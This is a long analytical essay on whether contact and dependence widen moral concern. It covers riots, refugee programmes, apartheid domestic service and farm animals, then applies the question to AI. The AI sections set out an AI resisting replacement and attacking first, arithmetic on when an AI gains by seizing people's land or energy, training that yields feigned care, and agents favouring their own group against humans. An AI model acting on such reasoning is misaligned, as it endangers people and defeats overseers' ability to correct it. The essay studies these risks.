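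Peace may also make it easier to form associations. Varshney answered that many of them dated from the political movements of the 1920s and 1930s, before the riots he counted. But he compared only six cities, so other explanations are possible. Calicut and Surat, another of his peaceful cities, had been trading ports for centuries, so the history that Jha describes could have produced both the associations and the peace. Steven Wilkinson, in *Votes and Violence* (2004), put more weight on state governments, which control the police and try harder to stop riots when they need Muslim votes.

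### How contact fails

In Kandahar, contact may have failed because trusting the wrong person was so dangerous. A landlord might earn 10 by renting a room to a harmless migrant but lose 1,000 if the tenant turned out to be an informant. Renting would be worthwhile only if he thought that fewer than about 1 in 100 migrants were informants. If he thought that 5 in 100 were, and was as sure of this as if he had already known 100 migrants and 5 had been informants, then months in class with 20 harmless migrants would lower his estimate only to 5 in 120, or 4.2%. He would have to meet about 400 harmless migrants before it was worth renting to one. In practice he would need to meet even more, because an informant would be friendly in class too, so he couldn't be sure which classmates were harmless.

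People whose opinions change may hide it from their own side. Going to a Syrian dance performance is a public act, and a Lebanese child may care what his cousins will say. The empathy lessons in Lebanon worked partly by making children think that their friends and family would approve of a friendship with someone of the other nationality. Mixed groups had no such effect on the children, and they did not change the parents' attitudes either.

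Leaders can make that pressure worse. While the Lebanese trial was running, the country's former president called the refugees' presence a "conspiracy against Lebanon", and in May 2023 the army began deporting thousands of Syrians. A politician who can blame refugees for unemployment has little reason to care whether voters get on with them. Two hours a week in a classroom cannot easily counter such speeches, and Varshney's study of cities that had riots suggests that even daily friendliness may not be enough.

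Others come to like the people they meet but see them as exceptions to their group. In the Israeli sports programme, 63% of participants made a friend from the other group, yet a year in the programme did not detectably change attitudes. War makes it easier to see friends as exceptions, since after each attack people have a new reason to think that their friend is unlike the rest of his group. Lowe likewise found, across preregistered trials, that contact changed how people treated those they had met more than how they treated the outgroup as a whole.

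Finally, friends may lose touch. Campers return from Seeds of Peace in Maine to towns separated by checkpoints, where they hear mainly their own side's account of the latest violence. Some stay committed to peace anyway. One Israeli who attended in 1996 was running a network of peace organisations 19 years later and traced her career to the camp. However, successful graduates are the most likely to tell such stories.

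### Whether contact still helps under threat

Defenders of contact can reply that it is associated with better attitudes even among people who feel threatened, as Van Assche and colleagues found. Some more direct evidence comes from conflicts. Scacco and Warren cite a 2013 study by Cyrus Samii, which found that bringing former enemies into one army after an ethnic war reduced prejudice. Asimovic and colleagues describe a natural experiment by Weiss (2021) in which Jewish patients in Israel became less prejudiced against Arabs after an Arab doctor treated them. Patients need their doctor's help and can see the doctor giving it, whereas two students on a computer course can manage without each other.

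The null results also do not prove that contact has no effect in conflicts. Across preregistered trials in all settings, Lowe found an average effect of about 0.1σ. A simple trial needs roughly 3,100 people, split equally between treatment and control, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The Israeli trial, with 138 children, could reliably detect only effects of nearly 0.5σ or more. Scacco and Warren had enough participants to detect the 0.43σ that Pettigrew and Tropp's average implies, but not 0.1σ. Their result therefore rules out the large effect on prejudice that surveys had led people to expect, but not the small effect usually found in trials.

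Whether contact brings even a small benefit may depend on timing. According to a 2014 study of Jerusalem cited by Scacco and Warren, more interaction between the groups can make violence more likely when tensions are high. The same encounters might be harmless or useful in calmer periods, so a programme that worked before a war could do harm during one.

Slightly warmer attitudes among a few participants will not end a war, so it also matters whether contact can change the communities around them. In *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) tested this in Nigeria, where farmers and herders were killing each other over land. They surveyed both participants and non-participants, and observed how the groups behaved at markets and social events. They concluded that contact can promote change in the wider society even while a conflict continues.

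## Contact between unequal parties

Two groups in conflict can usually hurt each other, so each has some reason to want peace. Other groups live closely together for generations while one side holds nearly all the power. A family and its live-in servant, for example, may know each other far better than any two classmates in a contact trial. Such relationships help show whether closeness leads the stronger side to want fair treatment for the weaker one.

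### Friends who oppose equality

Jackman and Crane (1986), in *Some of my best friends are black*, used survey data to compare the racial attitudes of white Americans who knew Black people with those of white Americans who didn't. They found that contact had limited effects, generally only among people who had both Black friends and Black acquaintances. It had almost no effect on views on policy. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the white people with both kinds of contact opposed any increase in the government's attempts to promote racial equality.

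Friendship apparently did little to make people support measures that would have helped their friends. These answers don't prove that the friendships were shallow, since a person can oppose a government programme without wishing anyone harm. Status also mattered, and white people whose Black contacts had lower status than they did could even have worse attitudes than people with no contact.

Jackman later offered an explanation in *The Velvet Glove* (1994), arguing that a dominant group does better with affection than with hostility because people who feel liked are less likely to rebel. In this arrangement, known as paternalism, the stronger side is kind to the weaker side but decides for itself what the weaker side needs, and expects deference in return. On this account, the affection can be sincere, but it depends on that deference, and neither side may notice this until the weaker side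 stops deferring.

### Domestic service under apartheid

Domestic service in South Africa was one of the closest forms of contact under apartheid, and the law helped keep it unequal. According to Jansen (2023), pass laws regulated Black women's presence in the cities between 1955 and 1985, and most could find only domestic work there. More than a million Black women are still domestic workers.

Dixon, Tredoux and Clack describe Muriel Mlebuka, who lived among her employers for 40 years, raised their children and exchanged many confidences with them, but remained set apart in their homes. "Everything in this story is about the backyard", she said of her life. Houses of the period often had separate servants' quarters, so segregation continued within a single plot of land.

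In the apartheid-era study that Pettigrew and Tropp included, white housewives who were close to their domestic workers thought somewhat better of Africans in general. Paternalism can explain how these attitudes were compatible with such an unequal arrangement. Suppose a fair wage for a domestic worker is 60 a week, and her employer pays her 40 and puts another 10 towards her children's school fees. The employer saves 10 and feels generous. The worker has reason to be grateful, but also reason not to ask for the missing 10, because the employer can stop paying the fees at any time. Both may honestly describe the relationship as warm.

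Durrheim, Jacobs and Dixon, in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of intergroup contact*, connect paternalistic relations of this kind with system justification, the tendency to see an existing social order as fair. People may find it easier to question that order after they leave it. Geyer, Tuffin and Kahu (2022), in *Confronting the "Racist Demon"*, studied how white South Africans who had moved to New Zealand explained the difference between domestic labour in the two countries. Such emigrants have to explain an arrangement that few people at home would have asked them about.

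### Friendly talk and false hopes

If closeness makes an unequal arrangement feel fair, the weaker side may expect better treatment than it gets. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested this in a laboratory. They assigned students to two groups and gave one group the power to divide course credits between the two. Before it did so, the groups met and talked about either what they had in common or how they differed.

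After talking with the powerful group about what they had in common, students without power liked that group more, paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fairer division. But the powerful group favoured itself whatever the two groups had talked about, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study.

These groups existed only for the experiment, and people who had known each other for years might have shared more. The experiment also had no group of students who never met, so it compares two kinds of contact and cannot measure the overall effect of contact.

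In a second study, Saguy and colleagues surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer showed less support for social change towards equality. Dixon, Durrheim and colleagues (2010), in *A paradox of integration?*, telephoned 596 Black South Africans and found that those with more harmonious interracial contact perceived less racial discrimination. *Let Them Eat Harmony* concludes from such research that psychologists have concentrated too much on making groups like each other. If members of a disadvantaged group come to like the people who benefit from their disadvantage, they may underestimate the injustice and do less about it.

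### Does contact discourage protest?

By 2020 many researchers accepted this "ironic" effect of contact. Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020) found it among 12,997 people in 69 countries in *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support for social change*. Among advantaged groups, people with more contact supported change towards equality more. Among disadvantaged groups, they supported it less, although the size and sometimes the direction of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured contact and support.

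*Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) pooled 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups, including Black Americans, Māori and lower-caste Indians. The outcomes were perceived injustice, collective action (such as joining protests or signing petitions) and support for reparative policies such as affirmative action.

| Outcome | Average correlation with contact (95% interval) | Expected share of studies with the opposite result | Positive contact, adjusted for negative contact | Negative contact, adjusted for positive contact |
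|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) | 31% | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Collective action | −0.06 (−0.13 to +0.02) | 36% | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Support for reparative policies | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.00) | 25% | +0.03 | +0.04 |

People with more contact were slightly less inclined to see injustice or act against it. The correlation was −0.07 (about 0.14σ), and among members of minorities it was less than half as strong as the correlation between contact and prejudice (−0.18). It also varies a lot. For example, Inuit with more exposure to non-Indigenous Canadians perceived more discrimination against their group than those who lived in relative isolation. Reimer and Sengupta estimate that a researcher would need about 2,500 participants to have a good chance of detecting a link between contact and perceived injustice, but the median sample had 287. Samples this small would by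 themselves produce many contradictory findings.

The last two columns suggest that the cause may be differences in unpleasant contact rather than in friendly contact. People who have many pleasant encounters with an advantaged group also tend to have fewer unpleasant ones. Suppose Thandi's white colleagues are polite to her, while Nomsa's white colleagues insult her. Nomsa is more likely to join a protest. A researcher who asks only about pleasant encounters will conclude that politeness made Thandi passive, although the insults may have made Nomsa active. Once Reimer and Sengupta adjusted for negative contact, positive contact had no clear association with any of the outcomes.

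Other explanations are possible. Activists may avoid making friends in the advantaged group, or a better-paid job may both bring people into contact with that group and shield them from discrimination. Almost none of the evidence can rule these out, because 126 of the 140 samples came from surveys that questioned people only once. The few published studies that followed people over time used the traditional panel model, which cannot rule them out either. Publication bias is also possible. The Vevea and Hedges method, which nearly erased the average effect in Pettigrew and Tropp's data, reduced the correlation with perceived injustice to −0.03. Another correction reduced it to −0.02, and a third made it slightly stronger, at −0.09.

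However, the average may understate the effect that critics of contact had in mind, because it includes studies of children and of people who only lived near the advantaged group. In studies that asked adults about direct, positive contact, the correlation with perceived injustice was −0.13, or about 0.26σ. The critics' claim is therefore plausible for perceived injustice but weaker for protest itself.

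The advantaged side's words during contact may matter more than whether contact happens. Reimer and Sengupta cite experiments in which contact increased people's willingness to protest when the advantaged person called the inequality illegitimate or supported change. Saguy and colleagues recommend meetings where people discuss both what they share and what is unfair.

Any complacency that friendship causes in the weaker side would matter less if friendship also made the stronger side fight for equality. Hässler and colleagues' results for advantaged groups seem to suggest that it does, but Sengupta and colleagues found no such effect when they followed white New Zealanders over time. Hodson and Meleady suspect that such correlations mostly reflect personality. People who dislike hierarchy and are not authoritarian think better of outgroups and probably mix with them more.

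### Ten thousand years with livestock

Dependence alone is not enough to widen people's circle of concern, as their treatment of farm animals shows. People have relied on cattle, sheep and goats for food, clothing and labour for about ten thousand years, and herders spend more time with their animals than most people spend with any outgroup. By Aktipis and colleagues' definition, people and livestock are highly interdependent, because each has greatly increased the other's numbers. There are more than a billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in the seventeenth century. Yet people kill tens of billions of chickens a year, many after a short life in a crowded shed.

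A farmer has a stake in his animals, but mostly in what the flock produces, and replacing a sick hen costs less than calling a vet. Suppose a shed holds 1,000 hens that lay 300 eggs a year each. An egg sells for 10 cents and a hen costs €18 a year to buy and feed, so the profit is €30,000 − €18,000 = €12,000. If the farmer crowds in 1,300 hens and the stress reduces laying to 285 eggs each, the profit is €37,050 − €23,400 = €13,650. The farmer earns more and every hen is worse off, although he depends on hens as much as before.

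The philosopher Bernard Rollin argued that traditional farmers had to look after their animals reasonably well out of self-interest, because animals kept in unsuitable conditions would have died of disease. Antibiotics and vaccines later allowed farmers to crowd animals together and still make money. If Rollin is right, farmers' dependence on their livestock once gave the animals some protection, but only as long as neglect was expensive.

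People may also think less of the animals they use. In a 2010 experiment, Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave some participants dried beef to eat and others nuts. Those who ate beef then felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals. This was a single small experiment on a brief change in judgement, but it suggests that people can become less concerned for a weaker party when their benefit requires harming it.

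Concern for animals has not closely followed dependence on them either. In *Man and the Natural World* (1983), the historian Keith Thomas traced the growth of this concern in England between 1500 and 1800 and found that much of it came from townspeople who kept pets and had little to do with farming. Much else changed in England over those centuries, but the people who needed livestock most directly do not seem to have led this change.

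### Pets

Few pet owners depend on their animals for a living, yet pets get names, medical treatment and sometimes funerals. Paul and Serpell (1993), in *Childhood Pet Keeping and Humane Attitudes in Young Adulthood*, surveyed university students and found that those who had been more involved with pets as children were more concerned about the welfare of other animals and more likely to avoid certain foods for ethical reasons. This is a form of generalisation from one dog or cat to animals the student had never met, and avoiding a food one likes is a small sacrifice for those animals.

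Auger and Amiot (2019) found that people who had more contact with pets had more positive attitudes toward animals in general. They also tended to feel less anxious around animals and to include animals more in their sense of self, which could explain the link. Anxiety seems to play a similar role in contact between human groups.

Selection is a problem because parents who care about animals are more likely to buy their children a dog and also to teach them kindness to animals. Adults choose their own pets, and the students in Paul and Serpell's study were recalling their childhoods. Researchers could avoid this problem if an animal shelter with too few puppies drew lots among families who wanted one. They could then compare how much the winning and losing families gave anonymously to a charity for farm animals. Even if pets increase concern for animals, the effect is limited, since most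 people who love a dog still eat pork.

Pets are as powerless as hens, but their owners know each one individually and would not accept a replacement. Owners also want the animal's company, which is better when the animal is content. Affection can therefore protect a powerless individual, but only while the owner continues to feel it.

### When the weaker side cannot refuse

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players treat each other well because either can stop cooperating. Without that threat, the stronger side can depend heavily on the weaker one and still give it little. Suppose a domestic worker's labour is worth 100 a week to her employer. If she could earn 60 in a factory, the employer has to offer about 60 to keep her. If the law bars her from factories and her next best option pays 20, the employer can keep her for slightly more than 20. The employer needs her equally in both cases,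 but her pay depends on her alternatives.

Employers who can easily replace one worker may be unable to replace all of them at once. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped using the city's segregated buses. They made up about three-quarters of the passengers, and many were domestic workers. Some white women began driving their maids to and from work, and the mayor asked them to stop because they were helping the boycott. These women may have been fond of their maids, but they also wanted the housework done. The boycott lasted more than a year and, together with a lawsuit, ended segregation on the buses, which years of affection had not done.

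If friendly contact really made disadvantaged people less willing to protest, they would be giving up their means of turning dependence between the groups to their advantage. In exchange, they would get goodwill that the stronger side can withdraw.

When a stronger group depends on a weaker one that cannot withhold its cooperation, that dependence alone gives the stronger group reason only to keep the weaker one alive and productive, and to take more care of individuals who are expensive to replace, such as a skilled cook as opposed to a hen. Closeness can add affection for particular individuals, as it does with pets and did in some South African households, but this affection often doesn't extend to the rest of their group. Hens cannot organise to demand better treatment, so any protection beyond what keeps them laying has to come from people who value animals for their own sake, or from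 laws that such people have won.

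## Would an AI that depends on humans come to care about them?

AI systems currently depend on people to make their chips, supply their electricity and repair their data centres. A future AI could be far more capable than any person and still need some of this help. That need would not guarantee people good treatment, since farmers need hens and often keep them in poor conditions. How people fared would depend partly on whether the AI had reason to treat them well, and partly on whether working with them led it to care about them. An AI could have such a reason without caring about people, just as a trader may keep his word to customers he dislikes.

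### Trade instead of war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in detail that an AI could have reason to cooperate. They consider AIs that can plan ahead, have some power in the world and want things that people don't want them to have. Under present law, such an AI is a company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and people who foresee the resistance have reason to strike first.

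Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one side attacks and the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Nobody could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because if an AI broke it, no humans would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to exchange computing power for a new drug. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

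This calculation ignores the possibility that trade will stop. If *w* is again the chance of another round, trade is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *w*) on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, the AI must expect trade to last at least four and a half years. An AI that expects its developer to replace it sooner would still gain more by attacking. A side that expects the other to attack would too, which is why Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to signal that people intend to trade.

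Jha's study of Indian ports and his experiment with Israeli investors have been cited as evidence that trade prevents violence. The ports are a less comforting precedent for AI, because peace there depended on Hindus being unable to copy or seize what made Muslim merchants useful. In Germany, attacks on Jews rose in Protestant towns once Christians could lend money themselves. An AI that learns to do people's work is in the same position as those Christians, because it no longer depends on people for that work.

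### When the AI does everything better

Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep people useful even to an AI that did every job better. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of time as Alice does, but it might run short of chips. Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as it can. It has 100 chip-hours a day and needs 100 repairs a day to keep its machines running.

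| | AI, per chip-hour | Person, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 10 | 0.01 |
| Repairs | 5 | 2 |

The AI is 1,000 times as good as a person at proofs and two and a half times as good at repairs. It could prove two theorems in the time it takes to do one repair, while a person gives up almost no proofs by doing one. Ten people can do all the day's repairs in five hours. If the AI pays them in drug designs that take it 5 chip-hours to produce, it saves 15 chip-hours a day, enough to prove 150 more theorems.

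The ten people also need food, which requires land and energy. If the AI took the land and energy, it would have to do the repairs itself, which takes 20 chip-hours, but it could use the energy to run more chips.

| What the AI does | Chip-hours left for proofs | Proofs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Does its own repairs and leaves people alone | 80 | 800 |
| Hires ten people | 95 | 950 |
| Takes their land, which supports 10 more chip-hours | 90 | 900 |
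| Takes their land, which supports 40 more chip-hours | 120 | 1,200 |

If nobody can stop the AI, it gains by taking the land once the land supports more than 15 extra chip-hours a day, which is a low threshold. A human body uses about 100 watts, so ten people need 24 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run a 700-watt chip for 34 hours. Solar panels would also capture far more of the sunlight on a field than crops do.

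The result changes if the AI has plenty of energy but cannot get more chips, because the land would then add nothing. Salib and Goldstein rely on this distinction. They expect an AI short of chips to hire people for many tasks, but accept that one short of energy would seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* suggests that computing power will stay scarce because transistors are approaching the size of atoms while cheaper computing keeps increasing demand. But an AI that is short of chips has good reason to build more, and that takes more energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might solve the energy problem too, for example by building fusion reactors.

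Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI would spare people simply because it had plenty of resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. That is the same share as $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. An AI that could use all the Sun's energy would likewise give something up by leaving Earth its share, so people would have to offer something it valued more than that sunlight.

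Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage, and gives an example of two countries that both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But he objects that the theory assumes both parties continue to exist. When cars arrived, a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was often worth less than the hay it ate. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about wages. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but the pay may be too low to live on.

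The economist Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein build on, concedes that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, but he expects governments to prevent this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* observes that comparative advantage would then no longer be what protects people. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues more generally that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection against it, but that trade adds no protection of its own. In one of its examples, the resources that people use are so valuable to the AI that it would rebel even if its chance of success were only one in fifty thousand. Conquest between states is different because much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a conqueror would have to win over or rebuild.

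Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would not restrain a sufficiently powerful AI ("We are dead either way"). Their claim is about moderately powerful AIs, for which war would be costly. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40%, so both would prefer a settlement that gave each of them more than that. The most that people could get from a settlement falls as the AI's chance of winning rises. If the war would destroy 1% and the AI had a 99% chance of winning, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting, so people could get no more than about 2% in a settlement.

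Property rights might also help a moderately powerful AI become an overwhelmingly powerful one. In *AI rights for human safety*, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, and would make their other rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people. When a reader asked in a discussion of the article whether AIs would soon own everything, one of the two writers replied that it depends on whether people keep an advantage at something.

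### Ants and mosquitoes

Pessimists sometimes sum up their case by saying that people don't trade with ants, a comparison that Grace (2023), the founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks is misleading. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing pests off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5. Even a deal to spare ants that left the house would be useful. People don't make these trades because they cannot explain the job to ants or bargain with them, whereas an AI could talk to people.

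Grace concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. In 2026 Grace described AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which will make thinking abundant and cheap. If so, people would have to offer AI something other than thinking, such as the repairs in the example.

In a debate in *Comparative advantage and AI*, one side holds, like Grace, that people would trade with mosquitoes if they could coordinate with them. The other replies that people are close to being able to kill every mosquito and might do it even if trade were possible. On this view, people hold back mainly out of some sympathy for nature. If that is right, people's safety would depend on whether a powerful AI cared about them, regardless of what they could offer in trade.

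### What the human mechanisms take for granted

People whose concern widens through contact already have certain tendencies. Today's most capable AI systems are built around large language models, which developers train to predict text and then to act as assistants. These models may not share those tendencies.

The simplest mechanism is familiarity, which may lead to liking because something an animal has met many times without harm is probably safe. If exposure were enough, a language model would already be fond of us, since it has processed more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. But exposure trains a model to predict people, which a confidence trickster can do very well without caring about his victims.

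Lower anxiety helps people empathise by removing an obstacle. A man who becomes less nervous around refugees can feel the sympathy for them that he already feels for his neighbours. If an AI has no sympathy to begin with, lowering its anxiety would not create any. An AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to attack them, and reassuring it might remove that reason, but the AI would still be indifferent to them.

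Reciprocity can lead to affection in people because, as Aktipis and colleagues propose, affection evolved to register a stake in a partner. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that evolution need not have done it that way. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes friendship as a shortcut that evolved when our ancestors were not yet clever enough to work out their interests by explicit reasoning. Another part, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that these ancestors were poor at deceiving one another, so they did better to feel friendship than to fake it. They were also poor at tracking who was related to whom, so they may have been kind to neighbours as well as cousins. On their account, a capable AI could instead calculate what each partner was worth to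 it.

A common identity relies on people already favouring their own group. A shared name or task can then extend that favouritism to others. A language model could learn this favouritism from human writing, and experimenters have begun to test whether AI agents favour their own side. If they do, they may not draw the boundary of their group where people would like. An AI might count everyone on a joint project as its group, or only other copies of itself.

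People also seem to understand one another by using their own minds as a model. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. In their account, our ancestors predicted what others would do by imagining themselves in their place, and came to feel some of what they imagined. An AI doesn't have a human body and did not start out with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside, and it could do so without sharing that pain.

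This argument is weaker for language models than for an AI that learns without human help, because a language model may have to represent something like grief to predict how someone in a novel will react to a death. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes much further, claiming that any superintelligence descended from language models will have human values as part of what it is, and that complex systems tend towards cooperation. But human writing is also full of cruelty, and people's values have been compatible with factory farming.

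Rats free trapped strangers without having gone through the tribal politics that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on fine details of our ancestry and brains. The rats' behavior suggests that some of those details may not matter. However, rats are also social mammals that raise their young, so this does not show what a mind without that ancestry would do.

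### A year of cooperation, in memory and in training

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that people could raise an AI like a child. Upbringing shapes human values by acting on human brains, and a different kind of mind might draw different lessons from the same experiences. Language models pose a further problem, because experience may not change them at all.

Suppose Maria runs a bakery and an AI assistant handles her orders for a year. A human assistant's brain would change during that time, but a language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust in training and that normally stay fixed while people use it. The software instead saves notes about Maria and adds them to the text that the model processes before it answers her. If she deletes the notes, the assistant will respond as if it had never dealt with her. If a rival baker gets hold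 of the notes and uses her account, it will respond to him as if he were Maria.

People's feelings about someone can change even when they don't remember what changed them. The neurologists Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio studied a man known as Boswell, whose amnesia was so severe that he could not learn to recognise anyone new. They had one person treat him kindly and another treat him badly. Boswell later remembered neither, but when asked to choose whom he would go to for a favour, he tended to pick the one who had been kind.

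The assistant's notes can still affect what it does. A note that Maria keeps her promises gives it a reason to trust her, and a note that her mother is ill may prompt a kindness that the model learnt in training. Models can learn some new behaviour from what they read, so notes might do more than this, but it is hard to see how they would create concern in a model that had none.

Cooperation with humans would change a model's weights if developers used records of it for further training, for example by rewarding the model whenever a joint project went well. The effect would then reach every copy of the model, including those that deal with people who took no part in the cooperation, whereas the effects of contact between humans rarely generalise so far.

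However, the developers would be rewarding conduct, and an AI that cares about its partner may act like one that merely has a stake in the partner, as with the grocer and the farmer while they still traded. When the two AIs act alike, they earn the same reward, so training on such cases does not favour the one that cares. And an AI in training always has a stake in pleasing people, because they decide how to change it.

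In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct because that instinct was far easier for natural selection to produce than the ability to plan for winter. Training likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves performance, whether or not the AI's designers intended it.

The squirrel example could also support a more optimistic view. If instincts develop more easily than plans, a general habit of kindness may develop more easily than the ability to work out who is worth being kind to. This is perhaps the best argument that cooperation could make an AI care, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe roughly this happening in humans. But the habit loses its advantage as the AI gets better at planning. Helping people who can give nothing back also uses resources, so training that rewards only results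 would tend to remove the habit.

Developers could respond by adding cases in which the AI has nothing to gain and rewarding it for helping anyway. This would work only if the AI believed it had nothing to gain, and a capable AI might suspect that it was in training. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* mentions another idea, training AIs in simulated tribes so that they face the pressures that made humans sociable. Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that even a second run of primate evolution would produce kindness. If Tomasello and colleagues are right that rivalry between groups widened human concern, a simulated tribe might also teach AIs to be loyal to one another at the expense of people, who would be outsiders.

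### Building concern in

If developers cannot count on cooperation to produce concern, they might try to build concern into an AI directly. Some researchers think this would not be very hard. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises by default in a brain that learns to predict its own rewards, because another's pain looks enough like one's own to set off the same response.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, replies that learners soon stop confusing others' experiences with their own. Tofu looks like feta, but people who have tasted both can easily feel differently about each. In the same way, a brain that expected pain whenever someone else stubbed a toe would learn that its own toe was fine. Byrnes concludes that kindness needs its own source of reward. He is trying to identify the innate drives that produce social feelings in humans,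 so that engineers can write something similar into an AI's reward. Humans are evidence that this can work, but nobody yet understands those drives well enough to copy them. The method is also meant for AIs that learn much as brains do, and today's language models may be too different for it to work on them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. This model is attractive because a mother cares for her baby without depending on it or needing anything in return, so an AI with the same instinct would keep caring about people when they had nothing left to offer it.

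A mother's care evolved because her child carries her genes, and an AI has no such stake in people. Hinton admitted that he did not know how engineers could give an AI a maternal instinct. Parents also decide what is good for their children, so even an AI that had the instinct might be paternalistic. Yudkowsky had complained in 2024 that when he refuted the argument that AIs would spare us some sunlight because it is abundant, people told him that AIs would "love us like parents" instead. Hinton's proposal is more careful because he thinks people would have to build that love into AIs.

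In a more modest experiment in 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues retrained language models so that the models' internal activity was more alike for prompts about themselves and prompts about others. The models then gave far fewer deceptive answers in a test scenario. The idea resembles the overlap between people's responses to their own pain and to other people's. But the drop in deception doesn't show that the models cared more about others. Byrnes's objection may also apply, since a capable AI has to tell its own situation from other people's, and later training could restore the distinction. The researchers can reply that they reduced deception with little loss of general ability, so the models seem to have kept the distinctions they needed.

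Some developers hope that AI models will learn to care about people from human writing and careful training of character. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the character it wants them to have, which it also uses in training. The company wants Claude to help people out of care for them. The case for this approach is that a language model has already learnt concern from countless human examples, so training only has to draw it out. The worry is that training could equally produce a model that only acts as if it cares. Anthropic does not treat the matter as settled, and the constitution asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, partly because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing.

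An AI that came to care about humans might later stop. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that kindness could disappear as an AI grows more capable and changes itself. A good reply is that an AI that valued people's welfare would see that losing this value would be bad for them, and so would have a reason to keep it. But that reason is only as strong as the concern behind it, and a weak concern might lose out whenever it conflicted with something the AI wanted more.

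## Experiments on how AI agents treat partners and outsiders

Researchers have begun to test language models with the experiments that psychologists and economists use on people. The subjects are often LLM agents, which are language models set up to take actions, usually with memory or tools. Agents have divided points between groups, chosen between products, played repeated games and assessed their colleagues. The results show how these agents treat partners and outsiders, but are weaker evidence of concern for others, because the agents rarely had to give anything up.

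### Dividing points between two groups

Some language models seem to have picked up people's habit of favouring their own group. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 language models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, trained only to predict text, favoured the ingroup and disparaged outgroups, as did some models trained further to follow instructions. But a model that completes "We are" is continuing text that a person might have written, so the result does not show which group, if any, the model would treat as its own.

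*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Each agent was given the persona of a pupil at the same boarding school and randomly assigned to Group A or Group B. In each trial, an agent divided points between two other pupils by picking one of 13 columns. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the first pupil and 6 to the second, column 7 gave each of them 12, and column 13 gave most of the points to the second. The agent received nothing from its choice, and the pupils never learnt who had made it.

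When both pupils came from the same group, the agents' choices averaged close to column 7. When one pupil came from each group, the researchers always listed the agent's own groupmate first, so a lower column number means more favouritism.

| Points an outsider loses for each point a groupmate gains | Average column, other group made up of agents | Average column, other group described as human |
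|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group most when this harmed the outsider least, but they also did so when the outsider lost more than the groupmate gained. In the version where outsiders lost two points for each point gained, column 7 gave both pupils nothing. Column 5, close to the agents' average choice, gave the groupmate 4 points and took 5 from the outsider. One agent wrote of a similar choice that it wanted to "support my own group member the most". The bias also grew over repeated trials, as agents wrote notes on their decisions and consulted them later.

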